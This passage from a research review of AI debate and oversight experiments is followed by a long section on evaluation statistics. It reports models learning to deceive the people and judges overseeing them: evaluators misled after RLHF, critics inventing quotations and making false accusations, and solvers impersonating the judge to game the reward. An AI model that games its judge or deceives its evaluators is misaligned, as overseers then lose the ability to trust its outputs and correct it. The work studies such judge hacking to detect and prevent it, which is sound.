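| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate significantly outperformed consultancy for the larger Qwen pairing and for gpt-oss, which had gained nothing on code. Elasky and colleagues count both as successes, bringing their total to five successes in eight combinations of models and tasks. But consultancy was an easy baseline to beat, because all three judges did worse after hearing the proposer defend its solution than they did with the solution alone. Compared with the solution alone, full debate raised the larger Qwen pairing's score by about five points, made no difference for gpt-oss, and lowered the smaller Qwen pairing's score by five points.

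The size of the gain also depends heavily on the measure. For the larger Qwen pairing, debate beat consultancy in mathematics by 15.5 points on macro-F1, 6.3 on balanced accuracy and 2.5 on plain accuracy. But on code, the same pairing's gain was about 14 points on both macro-F1 and balanced accuracy.

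## Judge accuracy when models are trained to win the judge's approval

In most experiments so far, researchers prompted a model to argue and then measured the judge's accuracy. In real oversight, the judge's verdicts also serve as training rewards, so the judge soon faces answers that training has favoured because they win approval. Accuracy measured before training can therefore overstate accuracy afterwards.

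An invented example shows how large the difference can become. Suppose a model gives right answers 60% of the time, ordinary wrong ones 38% of the time, and wrong ones containing a trick that fools the judge 2% of the time. The judge approves 90% of the right answers, 20% of the ordinary wrong ones and 95% of those with the trick. A crude simulation of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its approval rate at every step, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

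| Training steps | Right answers | Wrong answers with the trick | Answers the judge approves | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 2% | 64% | 85% |
| 5 | 96% | 4% | 90% | 86% |
| 50 | 67% | 33% | 92% | 62% |
| 100 | 12% | 88% | 94% | 15% |

The judge treats each kind of answer the same way throughout training. In the first few steps, training removes the ordinary errors and the model really improves. After that, the model can gain reward only by using the trick more often. Anyone watching only the approval rate would see steady progress.

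Judge hacking means winning the judge's verdict by exploiting its errors instead of being right. It is a form of reward hacking, in which training raises the measured reward without producing the behaviour the reward is meant to encourage. A critic can also hack a judge by getting it to reject correct answers.

### Human evaluators before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how training on human feedback affected human evaluators. It used two small, long-outdated models. Llama-2-7B answered QuALITY questions and argued for its answers, and Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs for APPS, a set of coding problems. The baseline was each model before RLHF.

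The researchers drew 250 questions from each set. For QuALITY, 35 freelancers had three minutes to check an answer against the story. For APPS, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers used the QuALITY answer key and the official APPS tests, an average of 34 per problem, to determine which answers were correct.

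The rewards came from automated scoring rather than from these evaluators. For QuALITY, the researchers trained two reward models, which predict human ratings. One learned from people's verdicts in the study by Khan and colleagues, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena. For APPS, a program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests, much as evaluators in a pilot had checked programs.

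| Task and reward | Evaluators' accuracy | False endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward from verdicts on similar questions | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, reward from Chatbot Arena | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, reward from two easy tests | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the share of correct answers barely rose. The false endorsement rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so their increase cannot come from the trained model making its mistakes on harder questions.

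Nine of the ten programming evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, though with so few people the result was barely significant (p = 0.049). The evaluators had not become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

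Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the QuALITY training could hardly have rewarded correctness. The code cut each story so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, the remaining text was not enough to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the story. When they repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, the trained model learned to pick the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

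They then gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the sign of reward hacking disappeared. When they withheld the full story again and kept the other two changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The change of model or the added reasoning therefore also mattered.

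The original researchers replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argued that they had withheld the story to imitate evaluators with no time to read it, and that many developers shorten texts in training. Even if they are right, the QuALITY results show what happens when the reward has little connection to the truth, which may not be typical of RLHF. The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. They also found shortened inputs for about a third of the programming problems, but said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that task. The programming result is therefore the stronger evidence, although it also depends on a deliberately weak reward.

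### Training debaters by self-play

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained copies of Llama 3 8B to persuade a model judge about QuALITY stories the judge could not see. They fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies because the ordinary version agreed with consultants 72% of the time.

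During training, a debater wrote two versions of each speech. The judge's final confidence determined which version had done better, and the debater learned to prefer speeches of that kind. The researchers trained a consultant in the same way, but without an opponent. They tested both on 433 questions with known answers. The baseline was the same model trained only to imitate earlier transcripts.

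Debate training raised judge accuracy by four percentage points. After consultancy training, the judge sided with the consultant about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but was no more accurate. The paper reports p < 10⁻⁶ for the gain from debate training, a p-value that seems too small. Four points on 433 questions is about 17 verdicts, and even if all 17 had changed in the same direction, a sign test would give p of about 0.000015, so the calculation must have used more than one verdict per question.

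Training also changed how much the models quoted from the story. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words than the baseline, while trained consultants quoted 70% fewer, though the drop was barely significant. GPT-4o, which had played no part in training, also judged the speeches. Debaters who did well with the training judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants had apparently learned some tactics that worked mainly on the training judge.

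Rebuttal explains little of debate's advantage here. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was 68% accurate with one consultant and 77% accurate with debate. It was 75% accurate when it read speeches from two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. The researchers assigned the answers that the models defended, so the experiment shows how training affected the judge's verdicts but not whether a model would learn to give better answers of its own.

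### Better solutions despite worse verdicts

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, let the model choose its answer. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model proposed solutions to the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, and also acted as the critic. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged whether to accept each solution. Training rewarded the proposer when the judge accepted a solution and the critic when the judge rejected it.

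The researchers compared debate with training the proposer alone, rewarding it based on either the judge's verdict or the answer key. They expected the first to set a floor and the second a ceiling. The judge never saw the key, and an automatic grader checked the proposer's answers on held-out problems. Each training step used 64 problems with eight debates per problem, and the published curves come from a single random seed.

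Solutions became more accurate in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate finished between the floor and the ceiling. With a copy of the Qwen model as the judge, the methods performed about equally well because that judge was nearly perfect from the start.

However, the Llama judge's own accuracy fell sharply after about 50 steps in the longer version of debate, mainly because it increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it first agreed that a solution was correct and then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

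The proposer could still improve because the training method compares each reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose that, after the critic's attacks, the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If 80% of the solutions are correct, the judge is only 35% accurate. But a correct solution still earns four times as much reward as a wrong one on average, so training still favours correct solutions. Judge accuracy can therefore fall while the model keeps a clear incentive to be correct. Sudhir and colleagues try to measure this incentive with their agent score difference.

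Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate, which always reward the critic for a rejection and give it the last word. They suggest penalising critics for false objections or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They also warn against reading much into debate's lead, because they put more effort into the debate prompts than into the proposer-only prompts.

### Debate compared with ordinary AI feedback

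In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported a similar experiment with stronger models and harder problems. They used a private set of problems resembling those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, with half for training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and half for validation. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not change during training. It could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself, slightly more than the model being trained could solve at the start, but that model soon overtook it.

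The baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The judge read a solution and voted on it eight times, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. In debate, the judge also read a short critique before voting, and the critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution. One model learned to write both the solutions and the critiques. An answer checker compared final answers with the key, but neither method used its results in the training rewards.

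To detect judge hacking, the researchers tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

TP, FP and FN mean the same as in the F1 score, and TN is the number of wrong solutions the judge rejected. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. A judge who approves 64 of 80 right solutions and rejects 14 of 20 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.44. Like macro-F1, MCC does not favour a judge who approves everything.

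Under ordinary AI feedback, the judge's MCC fell steadily. Kenton and colleagues report that the reward kept rising while true accuracy soon peaked and then declined. The model had learned to impersonate the judge or a critic in remarks within its solutions. These remarks appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

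With a critic, the MCC remained stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training method | Runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback without a critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| Reward from the answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate led ordinary AI feedback by 2.1 points, which is 45% of the gap between AI feedback and training with the answer key. The published intervals imply that the peaks are based on roughly 6,600 attempts for debate and 9,600 for AI feedback. The paper reports a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher, but notes that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. With four attempts per problem and a correlation of 0.5 between them, for example, the standard error would be about 1.6 times as large, and debate's lead would be 1.9 standard errors instead of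 3.0.

The stability after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there. Slower learning may explain part of this stability, since the researchers trained debate at a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and devoted only half of each batch to solutions. But slower learning would not by itself explain the higher peak, and late in training the debate solutions still lacked the impersonation that came to dominate the baseline's solutions.

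Debate alone did not prevent judge hacking. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players with measures like word limits.

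The critic also became less honest than its instructions required. In most runs, it was instructed to confirm correct solutions but earned reward only when the judge voted against a solution. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Against this judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Allowing the solver to reply restored much of the judge's lost accuracy, although the solver also made accusations and wrote some text in all capitals.

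A further test suggests that the judge was a bottleneck. The researchers kept the solver fixed and trained a critic with the answer key. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or may have changed its verdicts too rarely.

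Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues consider it essential to train the critic alongside the solver, because preliminary runs with an untrained critic did no better than ordinary AI feedback. Arcadia Alignment, whose experiment selected among sampled answers instead of training the models, found no measurable benefit from optimising the critic too. But selection can only select behaviour that a model already shows occasionally, so it may miss strategies that a solver or critic would develop over a long training run.

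### Systematic errors in the judge

Judge hacking depends on errors that a model can predict. Random mistakes average out over many verdicts, as in Roger's model of an inconsistent judge, but a model can learn during training to exploit a mistake that the judge makes every time. The impersonation trick is an extreme case because it works on almost any mathematics problem.

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata apply this concern to debate in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). In a recursive debate, the debaters keep breaking a disputed claim into smaller ones until they reach one the judge can check. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and a jury of diverse judges might reduce this risk. The argument is theoretical, so it involves no trained model or test questions.

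High average accuracy may not be enough. Suppose a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards any of 100 claims, and the judge has a 1% chance of being consistently wrong about each. The probability that the judge is wrong about at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A debater trained against this judge could learn to find such a claim, even though the judge is 99% accurate on average.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues found that panels of seven copies of one model did no better than panels of three. In the larger panels, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that combined different models and personas, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The debaters in this study defended fixed statements and were not trained against the panel,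 so the results do not show how well a diverse panel would withstand a debater that had learned to exploit it.

### What to measure during training

A single measurement before training would have missed the main problem in both 2026 experiments. Researchers should save the model at regular intervals and repeat the following measurements on each saved version.

| Measurement | What it can reveal |
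|---|---|
| Share of the model's answers that are correct | Whether the model is really improving |
| Share of answers the judge approves | Hacking, if approval rises while correctness does not |
| False endorsement rate | Wrong answers becoming more convincing |
| Share of right answers the judge rejects | A critic learning to discredit good work |
| Verdicts of a second judge that supplies no rewards | Tactics that work only on the training judge |

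Studies should report how often judges reject right answers separately from how often they accept wrong ones, because the judge in the Wells experiment erred mainly by rejecting right answers, while Wen's evaluators accepted more wrong ones. People should also judge a sample of answers from early and late in training, since tactics learned from a model judge may not work on humans.

The test needs questions that were absent from training, and answer keys or software tests that neither the judge nor the model can see. High approval on new questions is no evidence against hacking, because a model's ability to win approval can carry over to them. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on only a fifth of their problems, this ability carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical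 skills are more specific.

Every saved version of the model should answer the same questions, so that changes in judge accuracy don't reflect a different mix of problems. Researchers should include some questions the judge cannot solve alone and report those results separately, because the judge depends most on the model's account when answering them. If researchers use one held-out set to decide when to stop training, they need a second for a fair estimate of accuracy, because choosing the version with the highest score on the first set makes that score slightly too high.

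For tasks without an answer key, such as reviewing research proposals, developers could mix in some questions with known answers and track the judge's accuracy on those. Wells and colleagues mention periodic tests of this kind. The questions should resemble the real task closely enough that the model cannot easily tell them apart. Otherwise, it could learn to be accurate on the test questions and merely persuasive on the rest.

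## What small question sets can and cannot show

Researchers who compare a judge's accuracy across protocols, or across saved versions of a model, need enough questions to tell a real change from chance. Most of the experiments used between 20 and 1,000 questions per comparison, but their conclusions are about all the questions of that kind that a judge might face.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) applies the statistics of experiments to tests of language models, so that researchers can state how precise a test's results are. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger population of questions. A different sample would have given a somewhat different accuracy, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation.

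### Sampling error

If a judge is right on a share p of n independent questions, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions for each of their nine tasks. An accuracy of 75% on 128 questions has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, which gives an interval of about ±7.5 points, from 67.5% to 82.5%.

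The next table gives the margins of error for an accuracy of 75% at the question-set sizes used in several studies. The last column gives the margin for the difference between two protocols when each has its own set of questions. This margin is 1.41 times as wide because the errors of both protocols combine.

| Questions | Example | Margin for one protocol | Margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
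| 20 | One debate dataset in Engels and colleagues | ±19.0 points | ±26.8 points |
| 128 | One task in Kenton and colleagues | ±7.5 points | ±10.6 points |
| 433 | Test questions in Arnesen and colleagues | ±4.1 points | ±5.8 points |
| 976 | Programming problems in Elasky and colleagues | ±2.7 points | ±3.8 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. Pooling tasks also narrows the margin, but the pooled result describes only the average across those tasks. The five tasks on which Kenton and colleagues hid nothing from the judge contain 640 questions in total, which gives a margin of ±3.4 points.

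The formula relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) consider the formula appropriate for tests with thousands of questions. They argue that researchers should not use it for tests with fewer than a few hundred, because they find that it usually gives confidence intervals that are far too narrow.

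The problem is clearest with extreme results. In one of NYU's pilots with non-programmers, the judges were right in all ten consultancies. The normal formula then gives a standard error of zero, even though ten sessions can't prove that the judges never err.

| Method | 10 right out of 10 | 15 right out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 100% to 100% | 66% to 101% |
| Wilson interval | 72% to 100% | 61% to 94% |
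| Bayesian interval | 72% to 100% | 60% to 94% |

The Wilson interval contains every possible true accuracy that would make the observed result unsurprising. For each one, it calculates the standard error from that accuracy instead of the observed accuracy. The Bayesian interval here starts by assuming that all accuracies are equally likely. Each interval takes one line of code to compute.

For a score of 75% on 128 questions, the Wilson interval is 67% to 82%, almost the same as the interval from the normal approximation. The choice of formula matters more for small subsets, such as the 37 image questions that the expert in Kenton and colleagues' study got wrong.

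### How often a study detects a real difference

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. NYU's comparison of human debate with human consultancy had 154 and 96 sessions. Suppose that the true accuracies are 84% and 74%, and that the sessions are independent. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 154 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 96) = 0.054

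or 5.4 points. To reach p < 0.05, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 times as large, or 10.5 points. The true difference of ten points falls just short of that, so a study of this size would detect it a little under half of the time.

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between accuracies a₁ and a₂, each protocol needs about

n = 7.85 × (a₁ × (1 − a₁) + a₂ × (1 − a₂)) / (a₁ − a₂)²

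sessions. For 74% against 84%, that is about 256 per protocol. For 75% against 80% it is about 1,090, and for 75% against 77% more than 7,000. A study with a few hundred human sessions can therefore find large differences between protocols but has little chance of finding small ones.

Low power also means that significant results tend to overstate the true lead. Suppose debate's true lead is five points and the standard error is again 5.4. Only observed leads of 10.5 points or more count as significant, so every significant result in debate's favour is at least twice the true lead. About 15% of such studies would get one, and their estimates would average about 13 points. Even with a true lead of ten points, the significant estimates would average almost 15.

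When a small study finds a significant effect, it tends to overestimate the size of that effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse. The problem affects a whole literature if researchers are more likely to publish or cite significant results. A repeat of NYU's study would probably find a lead smaller than the original ten points, and it could easily fail to reach significance without contradicting the original.

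### Testing both protocols on the same questions

Some questions are hard under every protocol. If two protocols use different questions, one may get more of the hard ones by chance. A paired comparison avoids this by running both protocols on the same questions and analysing the differences question by question.

Here is an invented result for 128 questions:

| | Consultancy right | Consultancy wrong |
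|---|---|---|
| Debate right | 76 | 20 |
| Debate wrong | 10 | 22 |

Debate gives the right answer on 96 of the 128 questions (75%) and consultancy on 86 (67%), a lead of 7.8 points. McNemar's test, which Carro and colleagues used to compare answers before and after a debate, ignores the 98 questions on which both protocols gave the same result. The other 30 split 20 to 10 in favor of debate. If the protocols were equally good, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.10, so the lead is not statistically significant.

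Pairing still narrows the margin of error here. The 95% interval for the lead is 7.8 ± 8.3 points. Treating the two columns of verdicts as separate samples would give ±11.1 points, and matching the paired margin would then take about 1.8 times as many questions.

The same lead can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how often the protocols disagree.

| Only debate right | Only consultancy right | Debate's lead on 128 questions | Exact p |
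|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 7.8 points | 0.01 |
| 20 | 10 | 7.8 points | 0.10 |
| 30 | 20 | 7.8 points | 0.20 |

Studies should therefore publish both counts. Two accuracy figures on their own are not enough for a reader to work out the paired result.

Pairing is simple with model judges because they keep no memory of a question between sessions. A person who has heard a debate about a question can't then judge a consultancy on it afresh. With human judges, different people therefore have to judge the same question under each protocol. This still balances question difficulty, but it adds differences between judges to the comparison.

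### Questions and sessions that are not independent

All the calculations so far assume that verdicts are independent. In practice, they often come in clusters, as at NYU, where several questions came from each story and one person judged many sessions. Even large standard tests have this problem. MGSM, one of the three tests in Miller's worked example, contains the same school mathematics problems in several languages, and a model that can solve a problem in French can probably solve it in German.

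The design effect measures how much clustering increases the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of verdicts in each cluster, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) is the correlation between two verdicts in the same cluster. If ρ is 0, each verdict counts as a separate observation, but if ρ is 1, all the verdicts in a cluster are the same and together count as only one.

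Suppose the 128 questions come from 32 stories with four questions each, and the within-story correlation ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, so the 128 questions give as much information as 128 / 1.6 = 80 independent ones. The margin of error grows from ±7.5 to ±9.5 points.

Writing more questions about the same stories soon stops helping. With 20 stories and a ρ of 0.1, any number of questions gives at most the precision of 20 / 0.1 = 200 independent ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) therefore takes the number of sources into account when using earlier results to plan how precise an evaluation will be.

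Using the same judges repeatedly also reduces the effective sample size. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment, participants averaged 8.8 debates each. If verdicts by the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the design effect would be about 1.4, and the 448 debates would carry as much information as about 320 independent ones. Each claim also appeared in about 3.7 debates on average. A correct analysis has to allow for both kinds of overlap, for example by using a statistical model with separate terms for judges and claims.

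A less obvious kind of clustering arises when researchers run each question twice in assigned consultancy, once with the consultant defending each answer. The 128 questions then produce 256 verdicts. With two verdicts per question, the design effect is 1 + ρ, and ρ depends on how the judge behaves:

- A judge who ignores the consultant gives the same answer both times, so both verdicts are right or both are wrong. In that case ρ is 1, the design effect is 2, and the 256 verdicts are worth 128.
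- A judge who always defers is right once and wrong once on every question. Here ρ is −1 and the design effect is 0. The judge's accuracy is exactly 50% for any set of questions, so there is no sampling error at all.

Real judges fall somewhere in between. The safe method is to average the two verdicts on each question, then calculate the standard error from the 128 averages.

If questions share stories, the bootstrap should likewise draw whole stories at random, keeping each story's questions together. This is unreliable with only a handful of stories, because they give too little information about how much stories differ. Pairing reduces the problem somewhat. If a story is equally hard under both protocols, its difficulty cancels out when researchers subtract one result from the other, so only the correlation between the differences matters.

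### Repeated verdicts from a model judge

A model judge can give a different verdict when it reads the same debate again. Researchers can reduce this noise by asking for several verdicts per question and averaging them. But the variance of the average accuracy has two parts:

variance = (B + W / k) / n

B is the variance between questions in the judge's probability of being right, W is the average variance of the verdicts on a single question, k is the number of verdicts per question, and n is the number of questions. Extra verdicts per question reduce only the W term.

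Suppose the judge has a 95% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 55% chance on the other half. The average is 75%, B is 0.04 and W is 0.1475. For 128 questions, the margins are:

| Verdicts per question | Actual margin | Margin if all verdicts counted as separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±7.5 points | ±7.5 points |
| 10 | ±4.1 points | ±2.4 points |
| 100 | ±3.5 points | ±0.8 points |

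In this example, it is well worth collecting ten verdicts per question, but more would add almost nothing because the remaining error comes from which 128 questions the researchers happened to choose. The last column shows how misleading it is to count 12,800 verdicts as 12,800 questions. Kenton and colleagues made about five million model calls, but each of their tasks still had 128 questions.

How much resampling helps depends on the judge. If a judge always gives the same verdict when a question is repeated, W is zero and repeated verdicts add no information. If its verdicts are close to coin tosses on every question, B is close to zero and repeating questions is nearly as good as adding new ones. A small pilot with several verdicts per question can show which case applies.

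Repeated runs can also vary details such as the order of the answers or the wording of the instructions. This makes the result less dependent on those arbitrary choices, which adding more questions cannot do.

### Wrong answers in the key

Suppose that the answer key to two-option questions is wrong at a rate of e, and that these errors have nothing to do with the judge's verdicts. A judge whose true accuracy is a matches the key when both are right and when both are wrong:

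measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e = e + a × (1 − 2e)

The term e is the same for every protocol, so it cancels out of a comparison and leaves the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2e.

Michael and colleagues estimated that a fully informed judge would match their answer key 92.5% of the time, which corresponds to an error rate in the key (e) of 7.5%. A true difference of ten points between two protocols would then appear as 8.5 points. The number of sessions needed rises with the inverse square of the difference, so a study would need about 1.4 times as many (1 / 0.85²) as with a perfect key. If 20% of the key were wrong, ten points would shrink to six and the study would need almost three times as many.

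When errors in the answer key shrink a measured difference, adding questions makes the estimate more precise but does not restore the difference to its true size. Checking the key and removing bad questions does, so it can be a better use of a fixed budget than writing new questions.

Errors in the answer key are sometimes related to the verdicts. In the flawed programming tasks that Elasky and colleagues re-examined, both debaters followed the specification and the test was wrong. On such tasks, a protocol that makes the correct reading clearer leads its judge to disagree with the test more often, so the better protocol can score lower than a worse one.

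### Many comparisons, and differences near zero

If two protocols are equally good, a test comparing them gives p < 0.05 about once in 20 attempts. A study that compares them on nine independent tasks has a 1 − 0.95⁹ = 37% chance of at least one false positive.

The Holm correction limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. Suppose the three smallest of nine p-values are 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03. The correction multiplies them by nine, eight and seven, giving 0.036, 0.048 and 0.21, so the first two differences remain significant. The third does not, although 0.03 would have been significant on its own, and the procedure stops there.

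A correction for multiple comparisons accounts only for the comparisons that researchers count. If they try every combination of three sets of instructions, two measures and four judges, they have made 24 comparisons, even if they report only the most favourable one. Naming the main comparison before collecting the data avoids most of this problem, and researchers can still report the rest as exploratory.

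A non-significant result does not show that two protocols are equally good. Even if each scores 75% on a separate set of 128 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10.6 to +10.6 percentage points.

To show that two protocols are practically equal, researchers must first choose a difference too small to matter, such as five percentage points. They can then claim equality only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5. They usually use a 90% interval because this is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. If both protocols have a true accuracy of 75% and are tested on separate questions, a study needs about 1,285 questions per protocol for an 80% chance of showing that they are practically equal. Elasky and colleagues sensibly accompanied their near-zero results with the smallest gain they could have expected to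 detect.

### TASTE, a benchmark with 92 pairs

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. This benchmark has most of the statistical problems described above, and Baig et al. acknowledge several of them.

There is no answer key for the quality of a research proposal, so the benchmark uses the preferences of experienced people. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each question's proposals. They then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

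Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals if one researcher was strongly confident in both scores after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label. This rule gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. They then limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

To estimate how well an expert would do, Baig and colleagues compared the labels with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The researchers' scores agreed with the labels 77% of the time on the 85 pairs where they had a preference. Of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, and the others scored between 41% and 59%.

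**Is 60% better than guessing?** The paper's chart shades the range where about 95% of scores would fall if a model were guessing. For 92 independent pairs, that range is 39.8% to 60.2%. A breakdown in the appendix implies that Fable 5 was right on about 55.5 pairs, or 60.3%, which is about a tenth of a point above the range. The half comes from the scoring, which gives a model half credit when it assigns both proposals the same probability. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.05 for 56 right answers and 0.08 for 55.

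Small decisions matter because the margin is so narrow. Fable 5 refused some requests, which affected 9 of the 184 combinations of pair and prompt version. The researchers filled the gaps with Fable 5's answer to the same request in the other order or at a lower reasoning effort, or else with an answer from another model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The band is also calculated as if the 92 pairs were independent, which they are not. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, making up 40 of the 92, so a model that misjudges one of these proposals can lose several pairs at once. If verdicts on pairs sharing one of the four had a correlation of 0.2, and the remaining pairs were independent, the design effect would be about 1.8. The upper edge of the band would then rise to about 63.6%, above Fable 5's score.

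The clustering had a real effect on Claude Haiku 4.5's score. The model scored 56% overall but 40% on the 52 pairs without the four common proposals, so it was right on about 77% of the pairs that included one of them. Baig and colleagues accounted for clustering in their analysis of agreement between researchers, by resampling whole research questions in the bootstrap, but not in the band around chance.

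Testing many models also weakens the evidence for the top scorer. Fable 5 was the best of 19, so a Holm correction would multiply its p-value of about 0.05 by 19, and its result would no longer be statistically significant. The ranking also depends on the instructions. In the main test, each model had to predict a particular researcher's preference. When the models were asked for their own judgement instead, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, overtaking Fable 5, which stayed at 60%.

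Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it scored 62% on the 52 pairs without the common proposals. These results are some further evidence for Fable 5, but they reuse the same pairs, so they do not independently confirm the main result. The rise in accuracy is a net gain of about 11 pairs, and its p-value depends on how many verdicts changed in each direction. If 11 verdicts improved and none got worse, the exact p-value would be 0.001. If 30 improved and 19 got worse, it would be about 0.15.

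**Are models worse than experts?** Fable 5 was 17 points behind the human estimate. Treating both figures as independent samples gives a margin of about ±13 points, so the gap is significant but could be small. The human estimate is itself uncertain:

| How the researchers estimated human agreement | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Main method, 85 pairs | 77% |
| Only pairs that another researcher had scored in full, 50 pairs | 83% |
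| Without the four common proposals | about 70% |
| Other ways of choosing which pairs to drop | 70% to 82% |

Without the common proposals, Fable 5's deficit shrinks to about eight points, with a margin of roughly ±18. The evidence of a deficit is much stronger for the models that scored around 48%. Their deficit in the main test is about 29 points, and it would still be significant after doubling the variance to allow for clustering.

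The filters may also have made the human figure slightly too high. Before the discussions, researchers with any level of confidence agreed 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68% among those with strong confidence, and 83% when they had also scored the proposals two points apart. The 83% figure comes from only 18 comparisons of proposals written for the same question. Baig and colleagues checked the filters on the same data they used to estimate human agreement. Choosing filters this way can inflate the estimate, an effect known as the winner's curse, although requiring confidence and a clear preference is sensible in any case.

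Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, and one of them supplied 38, so a model could do badly because it has poor judgement or because it disagrees with these two people. The label-noise formula gives a rough idea of how much the labels limit scores. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers each pick it with probability a and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 77% implies that a is about 87%. A perfect judge would then match only about 87% of the labels, and Fable 5's 60% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 64%. The labels are probably somewhat more accurate than this, because the researchers who supplied them were highly confident and the others often were not.

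In November 2026, Sarah Wang tested newer models on TASTE and found that they still scored near chance, with GPT-6.2 Astra below it. A model that guesses on 92 independent pairs has about a 2% chance of getting 36 or fewer right, so a below-chance score suggests something other than guessing only if it is about 39% or lower.

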